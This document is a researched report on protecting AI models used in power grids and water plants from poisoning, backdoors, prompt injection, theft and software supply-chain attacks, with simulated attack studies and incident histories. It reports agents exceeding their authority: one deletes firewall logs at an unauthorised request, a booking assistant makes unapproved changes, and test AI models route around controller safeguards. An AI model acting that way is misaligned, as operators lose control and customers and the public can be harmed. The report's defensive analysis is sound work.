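# Securing AI development and preventing model manipulation in critical infrastructure

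## What has to be protected when critical infrastructure uses AI?

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would endanger public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water and transport. The engineers who run these systems have used statistical models and machine learning for many years to forecast, spot failing equipment and advise staff. Language models and AI agents are newer and are used mostly for office work. All of these models consist of data, ordinary software and a large set of learned numbers, and someone who changes any of these can change the output that people and machines rely on.

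Operators have four main defences. They can secure the development environment, meaning the machines, accounts, code stores and tools developers use to build, train and test a model. They can also screen code and models before use, control who has access, and monitor the model once it is running.

### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

A power station uses information technology (IT) for office work, such as email, accounts and planning, and operational technology (OT) to monitor or control physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts industrial control, transport and building automation systems as OT.

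Security staff can't treat IT and OT alike. Restarting an office server is a nuisance, but restarting the controls of a running process may halt production, so OT operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT equipment lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Older controllers may lack the memory to run security software. According to NIST, IT security programmes typically put the confidentiality of information first, whereas OT puts safety first and confidentiality last. Safety here means preventing injury and physical damage, and NIST considers any security measure that impairs it unacceptable.

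Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges it in layers from field devices (level 0) to business systems (levels 4 and 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) matches established and potential AI uses to these layers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies.

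| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors | Readings that train predictive models or show a deviation |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and similar devices that regulate one process | Small pre-trained predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control software and the operators' screens | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
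| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, for instance to detect threats |

The layers also serve as a plan for dividing the network. NIST advises firewall rules that stop a level 4 device from communicating directly with anything at levels 0 to 2. A stricter alternative is a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the plant and nothing back in. AI makes this separation harder to maintain, because the readings come from the bottom levels but the people and computers analysing them are often at the top or in a vendor's cloud. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant pushes data outward, so that the AI system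 has no persistent connection into the OT network. Some vendors now build AI into OT devices, which may then need an internet connection to work.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

A predictive model learns from past data how measurements relate to an outcome, then outputs a number or a category, such as the probability that a pump will fail. These models are the main type used at levels 0 to 3. A large language model takes a request in ordinary language and writes a reply. Its designers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An AI agent takes actions through tools, such as running code or changing settings. Many agents have a language model at their core.

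What an attacker gains from manipulation depends on which of these is in use. A falsified prediction or misleading advice has no effect until a person or control system acts on it, whereas a manipulated agent can make the change itself. CISA judges that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and wants limits on any AI that controls equipment without a human in the loop. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, restricts agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for planned NIST guidance, is less cautious. It lists agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously among the possible uses, provided that someone has tested and verified their guardrails, though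 incident response in a power grid is hard to classify as a low-risk task.

### A model that predicts generator failures

CISA illustrates the decision to adopt AI with a fictional operator whose industrial generator fails too often and costs too much to maintain. The operator wants a model that detects potential failures 30 days ahead. Success would mean 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The project needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and it has to protect that data in storage and in transit and log every access or change. Data collection has to stay under 80% of network bandwidth, and the model has to produce few false alarms because operators tire of them.

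The only risk CISA names in its example is that staff might replace equipment too early. An attacker would more likely want the model to give no warning while a bearing wears out. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA describes a similar maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data. The generator model can be limited in the same way, so that it can't start or stop the generator and can cause harm only through the people who schedule repairs on its advice.

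The operator can buy such a model, build one, or pay a vendor to adapt an existing one. This choice determines who controls access at each step, but the steps are much the same in all three cases, and several kinds of people could interfere with them.

An outsider has no legitimate access and must either break in or plant something harmful where the developers will download it. A supplier contributes code, data, models or hardware to the finished system. The supply chain consists of all the suppliers and everything they contribute. An honest supplier can do as much damage as a hostile one if somebody has broken into its systems. An insider works for the operator and already has access. Someone using a stolen account is an outsider whose actions appear in the logs under an employee's name.

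AI agents complicate this list because they can be the tool, the target or the cause of an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that attackers use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale. Attackers can also gain control of an operator's own agent. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys, which attackers can steal when organisations rarely change them or share them among several agents. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider had no authority to request this.

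AI systems can cause harm even when nobody intends it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted press reports of an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not reverse the removal. In critical infrastructure, an agent with write access to maintenance records could go wrong in the same way.

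### From the sensor to the operator's screen

Developers train the generator model on sensor readings stored in the historian, such as vibration, temperature and voltage. They combine these with repair records so that the model can learn which patterns preceded a breakdown. An insider, or someone using an insider's account, could relabel the weeks before several bearing failures as normal operation, and the model would then learn that the warning signs are harmless. This is data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A sensor supplier with remote access could do something similar by shifting the readings.

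The source code also needs protection. Its scripts clean the data, train the model and later feed it live readings. Changing one line to cap high vibration values would hide the worst cases from the model while leaving the historian's records intact. The change might come from a developer, someone who has stolen a developer's password, or a coding agent that has read hostile instructions in a document. Malicious code could also leave predictions unaffected but copy passwords from the developer's machine and open a way into other systems.

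Developers write only a small part of the software themselves. The rest comes as dependencies, packages that the program needs in order to run, maintained by people the generator's operator may never have heard of. An outsider who takes over a maintainer's account can reach every organisation that installs the next version of the package, which usually runs with the same permissions as the developer who installed it.

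During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, until the predictions fit the recorded failures reasonably well. No single weight corresponds to a rule such as "warn when the bearing runs hot", so a reviewer can't read the weights like code. Anyone with write access to the training server could train the model further on examples they chose, which would have the same effect as poisoning the data but leave the original data unchanged. An operator that starts from a vendor's pre-trained model also inherits any flaws or tampering introduced at the vendor.

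The developers then save the weights in a model file. Some file formats can also hold executable instructions that may run when the file is loaded, which makes the file a second route for malicious code. A supplier, or an outsider with access to where the file is stored, could replace the weights, add instructions, or do both.

Deployment puts the model file on a server that receives plant data, along with settings that are easy to overlook. If the approved model raises an alert when the estimated probability of failure passes 50%, an administrator, a thief with the administrator's account or an update agent could raise that threshold to 95%. Most of the warnings would disappear, even though the model file would still be the one the developers approved. Restoring an older, worse version of the model would do similar damage.

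In operation, the attacker can falsify the live readings before they reach the model or the prediction before it reaches the screen. Maintenance staff may not notice either change, particularly if they have stopped checking. CISA warns that reliance on AI erodes manual skills, and suggests training staff to verify a model's output against other sensors or their own senses. It also asks for a failsafe, a mechanism that returns a system to a safe state or to conventional control when a component fails. For the generator, that could simply mean returning to inspections at fixed intervals.

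A wrong prediction can result from drift as well as from an attack. Models drift, or lose accuracy, as conditions move away from those in the training data, for example after a plant changes its production process.

### Theft, alteration and deception

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, aims to improve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. Stealing a model violates its confidentiality. A thief can copy the weights, or approximate the model by sending it many inputs and recording the answers, while the generator's staff still receive correct warnings. Altering the model violates its integrity and makes those warnings unreliable. Encrypting the stored model file is a defence against theft, but it does not protect against poisoned data already used in training.

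An attacker who steals the generator model can test it in private until they find readings it misjudges, then use those readings against the real plant. Theft can also expose the operator's data because, CISA notes, traces of short-lived process readings may persist in a model trained on them.

NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the life cycle in which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Alteration during development changes the model itself, and the effect lasts until somebody replaces the model. Deception in operation feeds false inputs to an unchanged model, so a check of the model file finds nothing wrong, and the effect ends when the false inputs do. For language models and agents, the usual form of deception is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email.

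A backdoor needs both stages because the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during development and activates it later with a chosen trigger in the input. The generator model might, for instance, pass all the operator's tests but ignore every sign of overheating whenever one sensor reports exactly 61.7 degrees.

### Where each defence acts

The two basic screening methods are static analysis, which examines code or a file without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs the code or loads the file in isolation and records what it does. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, so the operator knows what to screen. Provenance is a verifiable record of where software or a model came from and how it was made. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark which shows that the holder of a key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the file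 was harmless when it was signed.

Access control rests on least privilege, which means each person, program or agent gets only the access its task requires. Under zero trust, the system also checks every request, including those from inside the network. The four defences apply to the generator model as follows.

| Step | Secure development environment | Screening before use | Access control | Monitoring of use |
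|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and repair records | Protected copy for training | Search for poisoned examples | Few people can edit records | Log of access and changes |
| Source code | Review by a second person | Static and dynamic analysis | Few accounts can change code | – |
| Dependencies | Approved versions only | SBOM; analysis of packages | Packages run with few permissions | – |
| Training and weights | Isolated machines; provenance record | Tests for backdoors | Few accounts can start training or write weights | – |
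| Model file | Signature on the finished file | Search for executable instructions | Few accounts can copy or replace the file | Alert on unusual copying |
| Deployment | – | Signature check before loading | Few accounts can change version or settings | Log of versions and settings |
| Operation and operator's screen | – | – | Read-only access to plant data | Comparison of inputs and outputs with expected ranges |

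False readings that arrive after deployment have already passed most of these barriers, so only monitoring and staff judgement remain to catch them. An attacker with a stolen account can get through access control, which admits anyone with valid credentials unless something else about the request looks wrong.

Screening and monitoring tools are tested on three measures. The detection rate is the share of bad items that a tool flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of good items it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. A tool can score well on the first two and still have poor precision when bad items are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 model files are malicious, and a scanner catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones. It raises about 109 alarms, but only nine are real, so its precision is roughly 8%. Real attacks on a plant's models are presumably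 rarer than that, and someone has to investigate every alarm.

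## What harm could a manipulated model do to a power grid or a water plant?

The harm a manipulated model causes depends on how quickly someone has to act on its output and on what else could stop a bad decision. Demand forecasting on a power grid is the simplest case, because a wrong forecast can lead to a power cut in fairly few steps.

### A demand forecast that is 3% too low

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Grid operators use a demand forecast to choose in advance which generators to start, since large ones can take hours, and then adjust their output during the day. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes what happens when an attacker distorts that forecast. If the forecast is too high, operators pay for generators they don't need. If it is too low, they schedule too few and may have to disconnect customers,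 which engineers call load shedding.

Suppose, for illustration, that demand will peak at 10,000 megawatts (MW) this evening, the operators always schedule 500 MW more than the forecast as a reserve, and their largest generator produces 400 MW. Real reserves vary from grid to grid. A forecast that is 3% low predicts 9,700 MW, so the operators schedule 10,200 MW. When demand reaches 10,000 MW, it uses 300 MW of the reserve before any equipment has failed.

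| Forecast error | Capacity scheduled | Reserve left at the peak | Balance if the largest generator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,500 MW | 500 MW | 100 MW spare |
| 1% low | 10,400 MW | 400 MW | 0 |
| 3% low | 10,200 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW short |
| 5% low | 10,000 MW | 0 | 400 MW short |

During the afternoon, the operators would see demand exceed the forecast and the reserve shrink. They would probably have time to start fast gas turbines, import power or pay large customers to use less. If these measures cost $140 more per megawatt-hour than the generators the operators should have scheduled, covering the missing 300 MW for three hours would cost an extra $126,000.

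The outcome is worse if the 400 MW generator fails at the peak. The grid's frequency starts to fall, and the operators have minutes at most to find 200 MW. If they can't, they have to disconnect about 2% of demand. They could blame a single 3% forecast error on an unexpectedly cold evening, but a run of errors in the same direction would be harder to explain.

### Experiments with manipulated forecasts

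*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) tested this kind of attack over 122 days on a simulated grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The simulated attackers could cause load shedding even when they did not know how the network was connected and picked their targets at random.

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) examines recovery from a blackout, when a network reconnects its customers in stages and has little generating capacity to spare. The simulated network has 123 buses and splits into four microgrids, sections that can run on their own generators. The software that plans the recovery relies on a demand forecast, which relies on weather data from outside suppliers. An attacker in this scenario can't see inside the forecasting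 model, but can query it and alter the weather data on its way to the utility.

Altering four weather values left 81% of the demand in one microgrid without power. Altering six left 22% of demand unserved in a second microgrid, and altering eight left 1% unserved in a third. The fourth microgrid recovered completely. The attack did not change the order in which the plan reconnected customers, so an operator reviewing that order would have found nothing odd.

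The worst result came from an error of less than 1%. The plan for the stage that failed was based on a demand of 2,822 kilowatts, but the true figure was 2,844. The simulation holds most generators at their planned output, so the balancing generator had to cover the difference and couldn't raise its output fast enough. "Failure" here means that the software found no way to run the network within its limits. A real crew could presumably reconnect fewer customers and try again, but the simulation doesn't allow for that. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more balancing capacity free for the later stages.

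A backdoor gives the attacker more control over timing. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, built one into models that forecast renewable generation a day ahead. They assume an attacker who can observe the model's inputs and outputs, knows which operating decisions depend on it, and can alter the training data. The attacker later activates the backdoor by inserting a trigger into the recent measurements that the model receives. Without the trigger, the forecasts were almost as accurate as an untampered model's. On a 33-bus network, for instance, the mean squared error was 0.050 instead of 0.046.

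Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to run four simulated local networks. When the task was to schedule power at the lowest cost, costs averaged 1.3% above the best achievable with a clean model and 18.5% above it with the triggered model. Voltages outside the permitted range became about four times as common, but still made up less than 0.3% of the total.

In one case, the triggered forecast overestimated solar power, so the network charged its batteries too little beforehand, bought electricity when prices were highest and interrupted electric vehicle charging. The voltage control settings did not change. If the network had been unable to limit vehicle charging, the software would have found no workable schedule.

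This attack also did more damage than an earlier backdoor method that moved the forecasts further from their correct values. Forecast accuracy is a poor guide to harm because an error at a critical hour can do more damage than a larger one at another time.

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, reached a similar conclusion about factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. They trained a price-forecasting model on the German market and gave the attacker full knowledge of it. The attacker tried to make expensive hours look cheap by altering the previous day's prices and the forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Both the direction and the size of the changes mattered. When the changes were small enough for a person to overlook, factories kept about 90% of what they gain from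 flexible production. Because the schedules had to stay within the limits of the production process, the attacker could cost the factory money but not push its equipment outside those limits.

### Errors in judging grid stability

Stability models must predict within seconds whether a grid's voltages will recover or collapse after a fault such as a short circuit. In *QSTAformer*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained one on data from a simulated 39-bus grid, supplemented with synthetic examples, and it classified about 99.9% of cases correctly. They then altered the voltage readings, in most tests by 1% to 5% of the normal voltage. In some tests the attacker knew everything about the model, and in others the attacker had only partial information, such as the type of input and the output probabilities.

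Accuracy fell to about 20% in one attack where the attacker had partial knowledge, and other attacks made the model misclassify almost everything. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time. Training the model on altered readings brought its average accuracy under attack back above 95%, but the test used the same three types of attack as the training, so a new type might be more effective.

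Li and colleagues did not simulate what would happen to the grid next. In their design, however, a prediction of instability immediately starts emergency measures, and nobody in the control room would have time to check the result. A false alarm could therefore disrupt a healthy grid, and a missed warning could leave a failing one without those measures.

### A water plant's attack detector learns the wrong lesson

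Water plants can use machine learning to detect attacks on their equipment. An anomaly detector learns the normal pressures, flows and tank levels, then raises an alarm when the readings depart from them. Much of the research uses recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a working test plant. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), researchers ran the plant normally for seven days and attacked it 36 times over the next four. Some attacks aimed to overflow tanks, break pipes or stop filtration. For instance, an attacker who makes a tank's level sensor read too low can cause the pump to keep filling the tank when it is already full.

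*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some of these attack recordings end up in the data meant to show normal operation. The attacker in the study knows roughly how the detector works and can change its training data, but has no access to the detector once it is running. The study measured 11 detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

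The best detector, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, scored 0.881 with clean training data. After the researchers added attack records equal to 1% of the normal data, its score fell to 0.440. Scores fell further for three detectors that judge a reading by its closest neighbours in the training data, from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. Each of the three missed more than 70% of the attack readings in at least one test. Adding random noise to the normal readings had little effect, although the researchers tried only one noise level.

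Four simpler detectors barely changed, even when the added records amounted to 10%, but they were worse to begin with. The steadiest of them, which isolates unusual readings by repeatedly splitting the data at random, missed 42% of attack readings when trained on clean data, while the neural network missed 20%. A plant that chooses its detector only by performance on clean data may therefore pick one that is easy to poison.

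An attacker who has poisoned a detector still needs a way to interfere with the pumps or sensors to make a tank overflow, but has more time to do so because the detector doesn't raise the alarm.

### What stands between a wrong output and physical damage

Most of the models described here do not operate equipment directly. If a model only advises, a person can reject its advice, and may have other information to check it against. In the forecasting example, the operators can see actual demand rising regardless of the forecast. This safeguard fails if the attacker has also falsified the readings on the operators' screens, or if they have only seconds to decide.

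Local controllers often have their own limits. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen let AI models attack a replica of a factory control network. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in another run a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often found another route, and they met all eight of the test's objectives.

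Protection relays are the next barrier on a power grid. They measure current, voltage or frequency locally and open circuit breakers when a value passes a set limit. They don't use the demand forecast, so a wrong forecast can't stop them from working. Some relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers if the frequency drops too far, which protects generators from damage but leaves those customers without power.

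A water plant can have similar devices, such as a float switch that cuts power to the pump when a tank is nearly full. The switch would prevent an overflow even if the model and the operator's screen both showed the tank half empty. It has to be independent of the AI system, with its own sensor and wiring, because a switch that relied on the falsified level reading would fail along with the model.

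An attacker may also be able to reach a safety device that communicates over the network. In Booz Allen's test, an AI model found a protection relay that sent the same unanswered request every second. The model worked out how to impersonate the device that should have answered, which might have let it take control of the relay under the right conditions.

Relays and switches respond to extreme values, so they offer little protection against harm that builds up slowly. They won't trip when a utility overpays for electricity every evening or when maintenance staff postpone a repair on bad advice. To catch this kind of harm, the operator depends on people who check the model's results against what happened.

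### How realistic the experiments are

All of the grid experiments ran on simulated networks, the largest with 123 buses, and assumed attackers with extensive access. Kortmann and Cramer made this assumption so they could study the effect on production schedules. Chao and colleagues' attacker must control incoming weather data and query the forecasting model hundreds of times for each round of adjustments. Chen and colleagues describe their attacker as having only "black-box" access, but this attacker can change both the training data and the live measurements. Anyone with that much access to a utility might be able to cause harm more directly.

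An attacker also has to keep false readings consistent with physics. Power flowing into a point on the grid has to equal power flowing out, and control centres reject measurements that don't fit together. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) compared a standard attack on image-recognition models with the same attack on a model that detects falsified grid data. The attack worked well on the image models but rarely on the grid model, and larger changes to the grid data made the mismatch between readings more obvious.

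Attackers can sometimes work within these constraints. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) tested a neural network that estimates voltages across a grid. It searched for inputs that made the network's estimate wrong by at least 4% of the normal voltage while the true voltage was well below the permitted minimum. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, mostly by changing no more than two inputs.

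The water experiment has a different weakness. Ozbek and colleagues split most of their data at random, so moments from the same attack could end up in both the training and the test data. They may therefore have tested a poisoned detector on readings almost identical to those it had learned to treat as normal. A real attacker would need recordings of the planned attack, or of something very like it.

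The recordings are also old and tidier than a real plant's data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) dates the SWaT data to December 2015 and leaves out the plant's chemical sensors because their baseline drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between recordings. About 12% of the readings in Ozbek and colleagues' data came from attacks. Attacks would make up a far smaller share in a real plant, which would lower the detectors' precision.

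Some of the assumptions favour the defender, though. Ozbek and colleagues inserted existing attack records instead of designing the most damaging ones, and they set each detector's alarm threshold with clean, correctly labelled data. An intruder who could edit the plant's records might have corrupted that data too. The experiments are good evidence that small changes can mislead these models, but they can't show how often an attacker would succeed against a working utility or how much damage would follow.

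### The record of real cases

A news search in October 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone manipulating an AI model used to run a power grid or water plant. A single search could easily miss one, and a utility might mistake a manipulated model for one that had become less accurate over time. The closest match is a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of demand forecasts. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions the attack but doesn't claim that the attackers changed a forecast or a model.

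The attacks that have caused physical effects directly targeted control equipment. Help Net Security reports that over about six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports an attack on 30 community water systems in Minnesota in July 2026 and a warning from US agencies about AI-assisted malware aimed at Siemens controllers.

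Many of these break-ins need very little skill, and an attacker who can carry one out has no need to poison a model. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by nathanhammer that draws on official records, describes how attackers reached a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. Staff took it offline and ran the station by hand. Two months later, in Muleshoe, Texas, attackers guessed the password for a control screen, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

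Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to attack a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports the security company Dragos's findings on the attack. Claude helped plan the intrusion, wrote malicious tools and compiled lists of likely passwords. The intruder broke into the utility's office network and tried to go further, but Dragos found no evidence that they compromised the operational systems, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

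Booz Allen's AI models got further in the laboratory. In one run, the AI broke through the network's outer defences and was active in the control zone a little more than 16 minutes later. One model found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices. It could have used the gateway to send commands while showing operators false readings. Any predictive model that took its data from the same gateway could have received them too.

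## How have attackers reached the places where AI is built?

Attackers have mostly got in through the software packages that AI developers install and the automated systems that publish them. They usually wanted passwords and keys. None of the package attacks described here is known to have changed a model, although some of the stolen credentials could have let an attacker do so.

Python developers usually download packages from PyPI, a public index, and JavaScript developers use a similar index, npm. Many projects publish through a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test, package and upload the code. The pipeline often logs in to the index with a token, a secret string that works like a password. Anyone who copies the token can publish under the project's name.

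Most malware on PyPI arrives in new, obscure packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The more damaging attacks insert malicious code into packages that thousands of organisations already use.

### A stranger's package with a familiar name

PyTorch is software for building neural networks. In December 2022, its nightly version, an experimental build with the newest features, depended on a package named torchtriton. PyTorch distributed this package from its own server, but someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The standard Python installer gave PyPI precedence, so it fetched that package instead of PyTorch's.

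This went on from 25 to 30 December, when PyTorch learned of the problem. A program in the package copied login keys, system settings and up to 1,000 small files from the user's home directory, then sent them to an outside server. The program ran only if a developer's code loaded torchtriton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

The package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). Nobody at PyTorch had taken the simple precaution of reserving the package's name on PyPI. The project then renamed its dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI.

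### Outsiders inside the build pipeline

In December 2024, attackers targeted Ultralytics, a widely used package for image recognition. They tampered with cached files that the build pipeline reuses to save time, and the pipeline packaged their code with the genuine software. The first malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours and a second for one hour, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*.

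Two days later, the attackers published two more versions with a token that still worked, probably left over from an older publishing method. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that they used this access only to mine cryptocurrency on the victims' computers.

Investigators could work out what happened because the pipeline left public provenance records. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that these records linked the first malicious releases to the project's genuine pipeline, which pointed to tampering with the source code or the build. The later releases had no such records, so they had to come from outside the pipeline. The missing records could also have warned users, but installation tools did not yet check for them. Ultralytics lacked a clean cache for its releases and had not revoked a token it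 no longer needed.

The attack on Nx in August 2025 also began in a pipeline. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with about 6 million installs a week. According to the project's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), a flaw in an automatic check on proposed code changes let an outsider run commands in the pipeline. The pipeline had permission to change the project's code repository and start a release, so the attacker could use it to steal the publishing token.

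Nx had some warning before the attack. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the flaw to 21 August and reports that a security researcher pointed it out publicly about six hours later. The Nx team tried to remove it the next day but left the faulty version reachable. The attacker stole the token on 24 August and on 26 August published malicious packages that stayed up for four hours.

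The packages searched developers' machines for secrets, tried to use any AI tools installed there, and posted what they found on public pages under the victims' accounts. More than 2,000 secrets leaked this way, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*. The attackers then used stolen tokens to make thousands of private code repositories public.

Members of the public alerted Nx, and the team could tell from the packages' missing provenance records that they had not come from its pipeline. Nx already had frequent security audits and required a review of every code change. Strumpflohner thinks the critical mistake was that anyone who got into the code store could also publish. Nx now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

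### A security scanner that leaked the keys

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. The software lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. It is an attractive target because developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week and many deployments hold access keys for several AI services.

The first attack began with Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's pipeline used to scan software for security flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that compromised Trivy on 19 March, spread to npm packages and another security tool, and then reached the Python packages LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx on 27 March. In such attacks, credentials stolen from one project can give attackers access to the next.

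*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. The pipeline didn't pin the Trivy scanner to a known version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need for scanning. The attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI without having to change LiteLLM's source code.

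Researchers at the company FutureSearch noticed the malware about an hour after the first upload. A fault made it launch more and more copies of itself until their system crashed, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. Willison (2026) notes in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* that one of the researchers, Callum McMahon, confirmed the malware with help from Claude and then reported it to PyPI. The attackers flooded the public discussion with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it.

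The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions a Google investigation that used a window of more than six hours. PyPI ran the index and published a timeline of each stage, so its figure is probably the most reliable.

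PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. It estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned, so they fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program with its dependencies, used pinned versions and was unaffected.

The number of victims is less certain. A security company later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including Samsung's and Cisco's. A domain's presence in the archive shows that some of the organisation's data leaked, but does not prove that the attackers then entered its systems.

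### A malicious release with a valid signature

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its pipeline, introduced short-lived credentials and began signing its Docker images. But on 21 October 2026, the new pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) gives LiteLLM's first account of the attack. The attacker apparently had stolen tokens for three engineers' accounts. They used one account to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records useful to investigators. LiteLLM first thought the tokens had leaked from the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. It later warned that parts of its early updates were wrong or incomplete, so the details need some caution.

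If the three engineers' account is right, LiteLLM did require a second person to approve a release, but the attacker could act as both people. It lacked an approval step that a stolen token could not complete. The signature did not help users either, because it came from the pipeline that the attacker controlled. One visible clue was in the Docker image's build records, which gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine code store is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen.

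The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and in the Docker images for 2 hours 34 minutes. This time the official images were affected, including one labeled "main-stable". Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

The attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems. Some keys came from build machines and others from computing clusters, which are groups of servers that share work. The attacker checked whether the keys gave access to AI models and, in a few cases, listed the victim's user accounts and permissions. With the right permissions, the keys could also expose training data or let someone replace a stored model file.

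### Faster detection in late 2026

Shai-Hulud is malware that steals publishing credentials and uses them to insert itself into the victim's other packages. In May 2026, a version of it spread to more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including one from the AI company Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

On 8 October, researchers found malware linked to Shai-Hulud in a package from Tensorlake, whose service runs AI agents in isolation. They detected it in about 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Tensorlake's isolation worked as designed but didn't protect developers, because they install the package on their own machines, outside the isolated environment. In some cases, the malware could also wipe a victim's home directory if the victim revoked a stolen token, which is normally the first step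 after a theft.

It is unclear how the attackers got permission to publish the Tensorlake package. Researchers noted similarities to an earlier campaign that used stolen publishing credentials. Attackers can get such credentials without compromising a pipeline. In September 2025, someone posing as npm's support staff tricked the maintainer of several popular packages into giving up access.

On 17 November 2026, somebody published a malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded a second malicious version, which lasted about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads in total, far fewer than in the LiteLLM attack in March.

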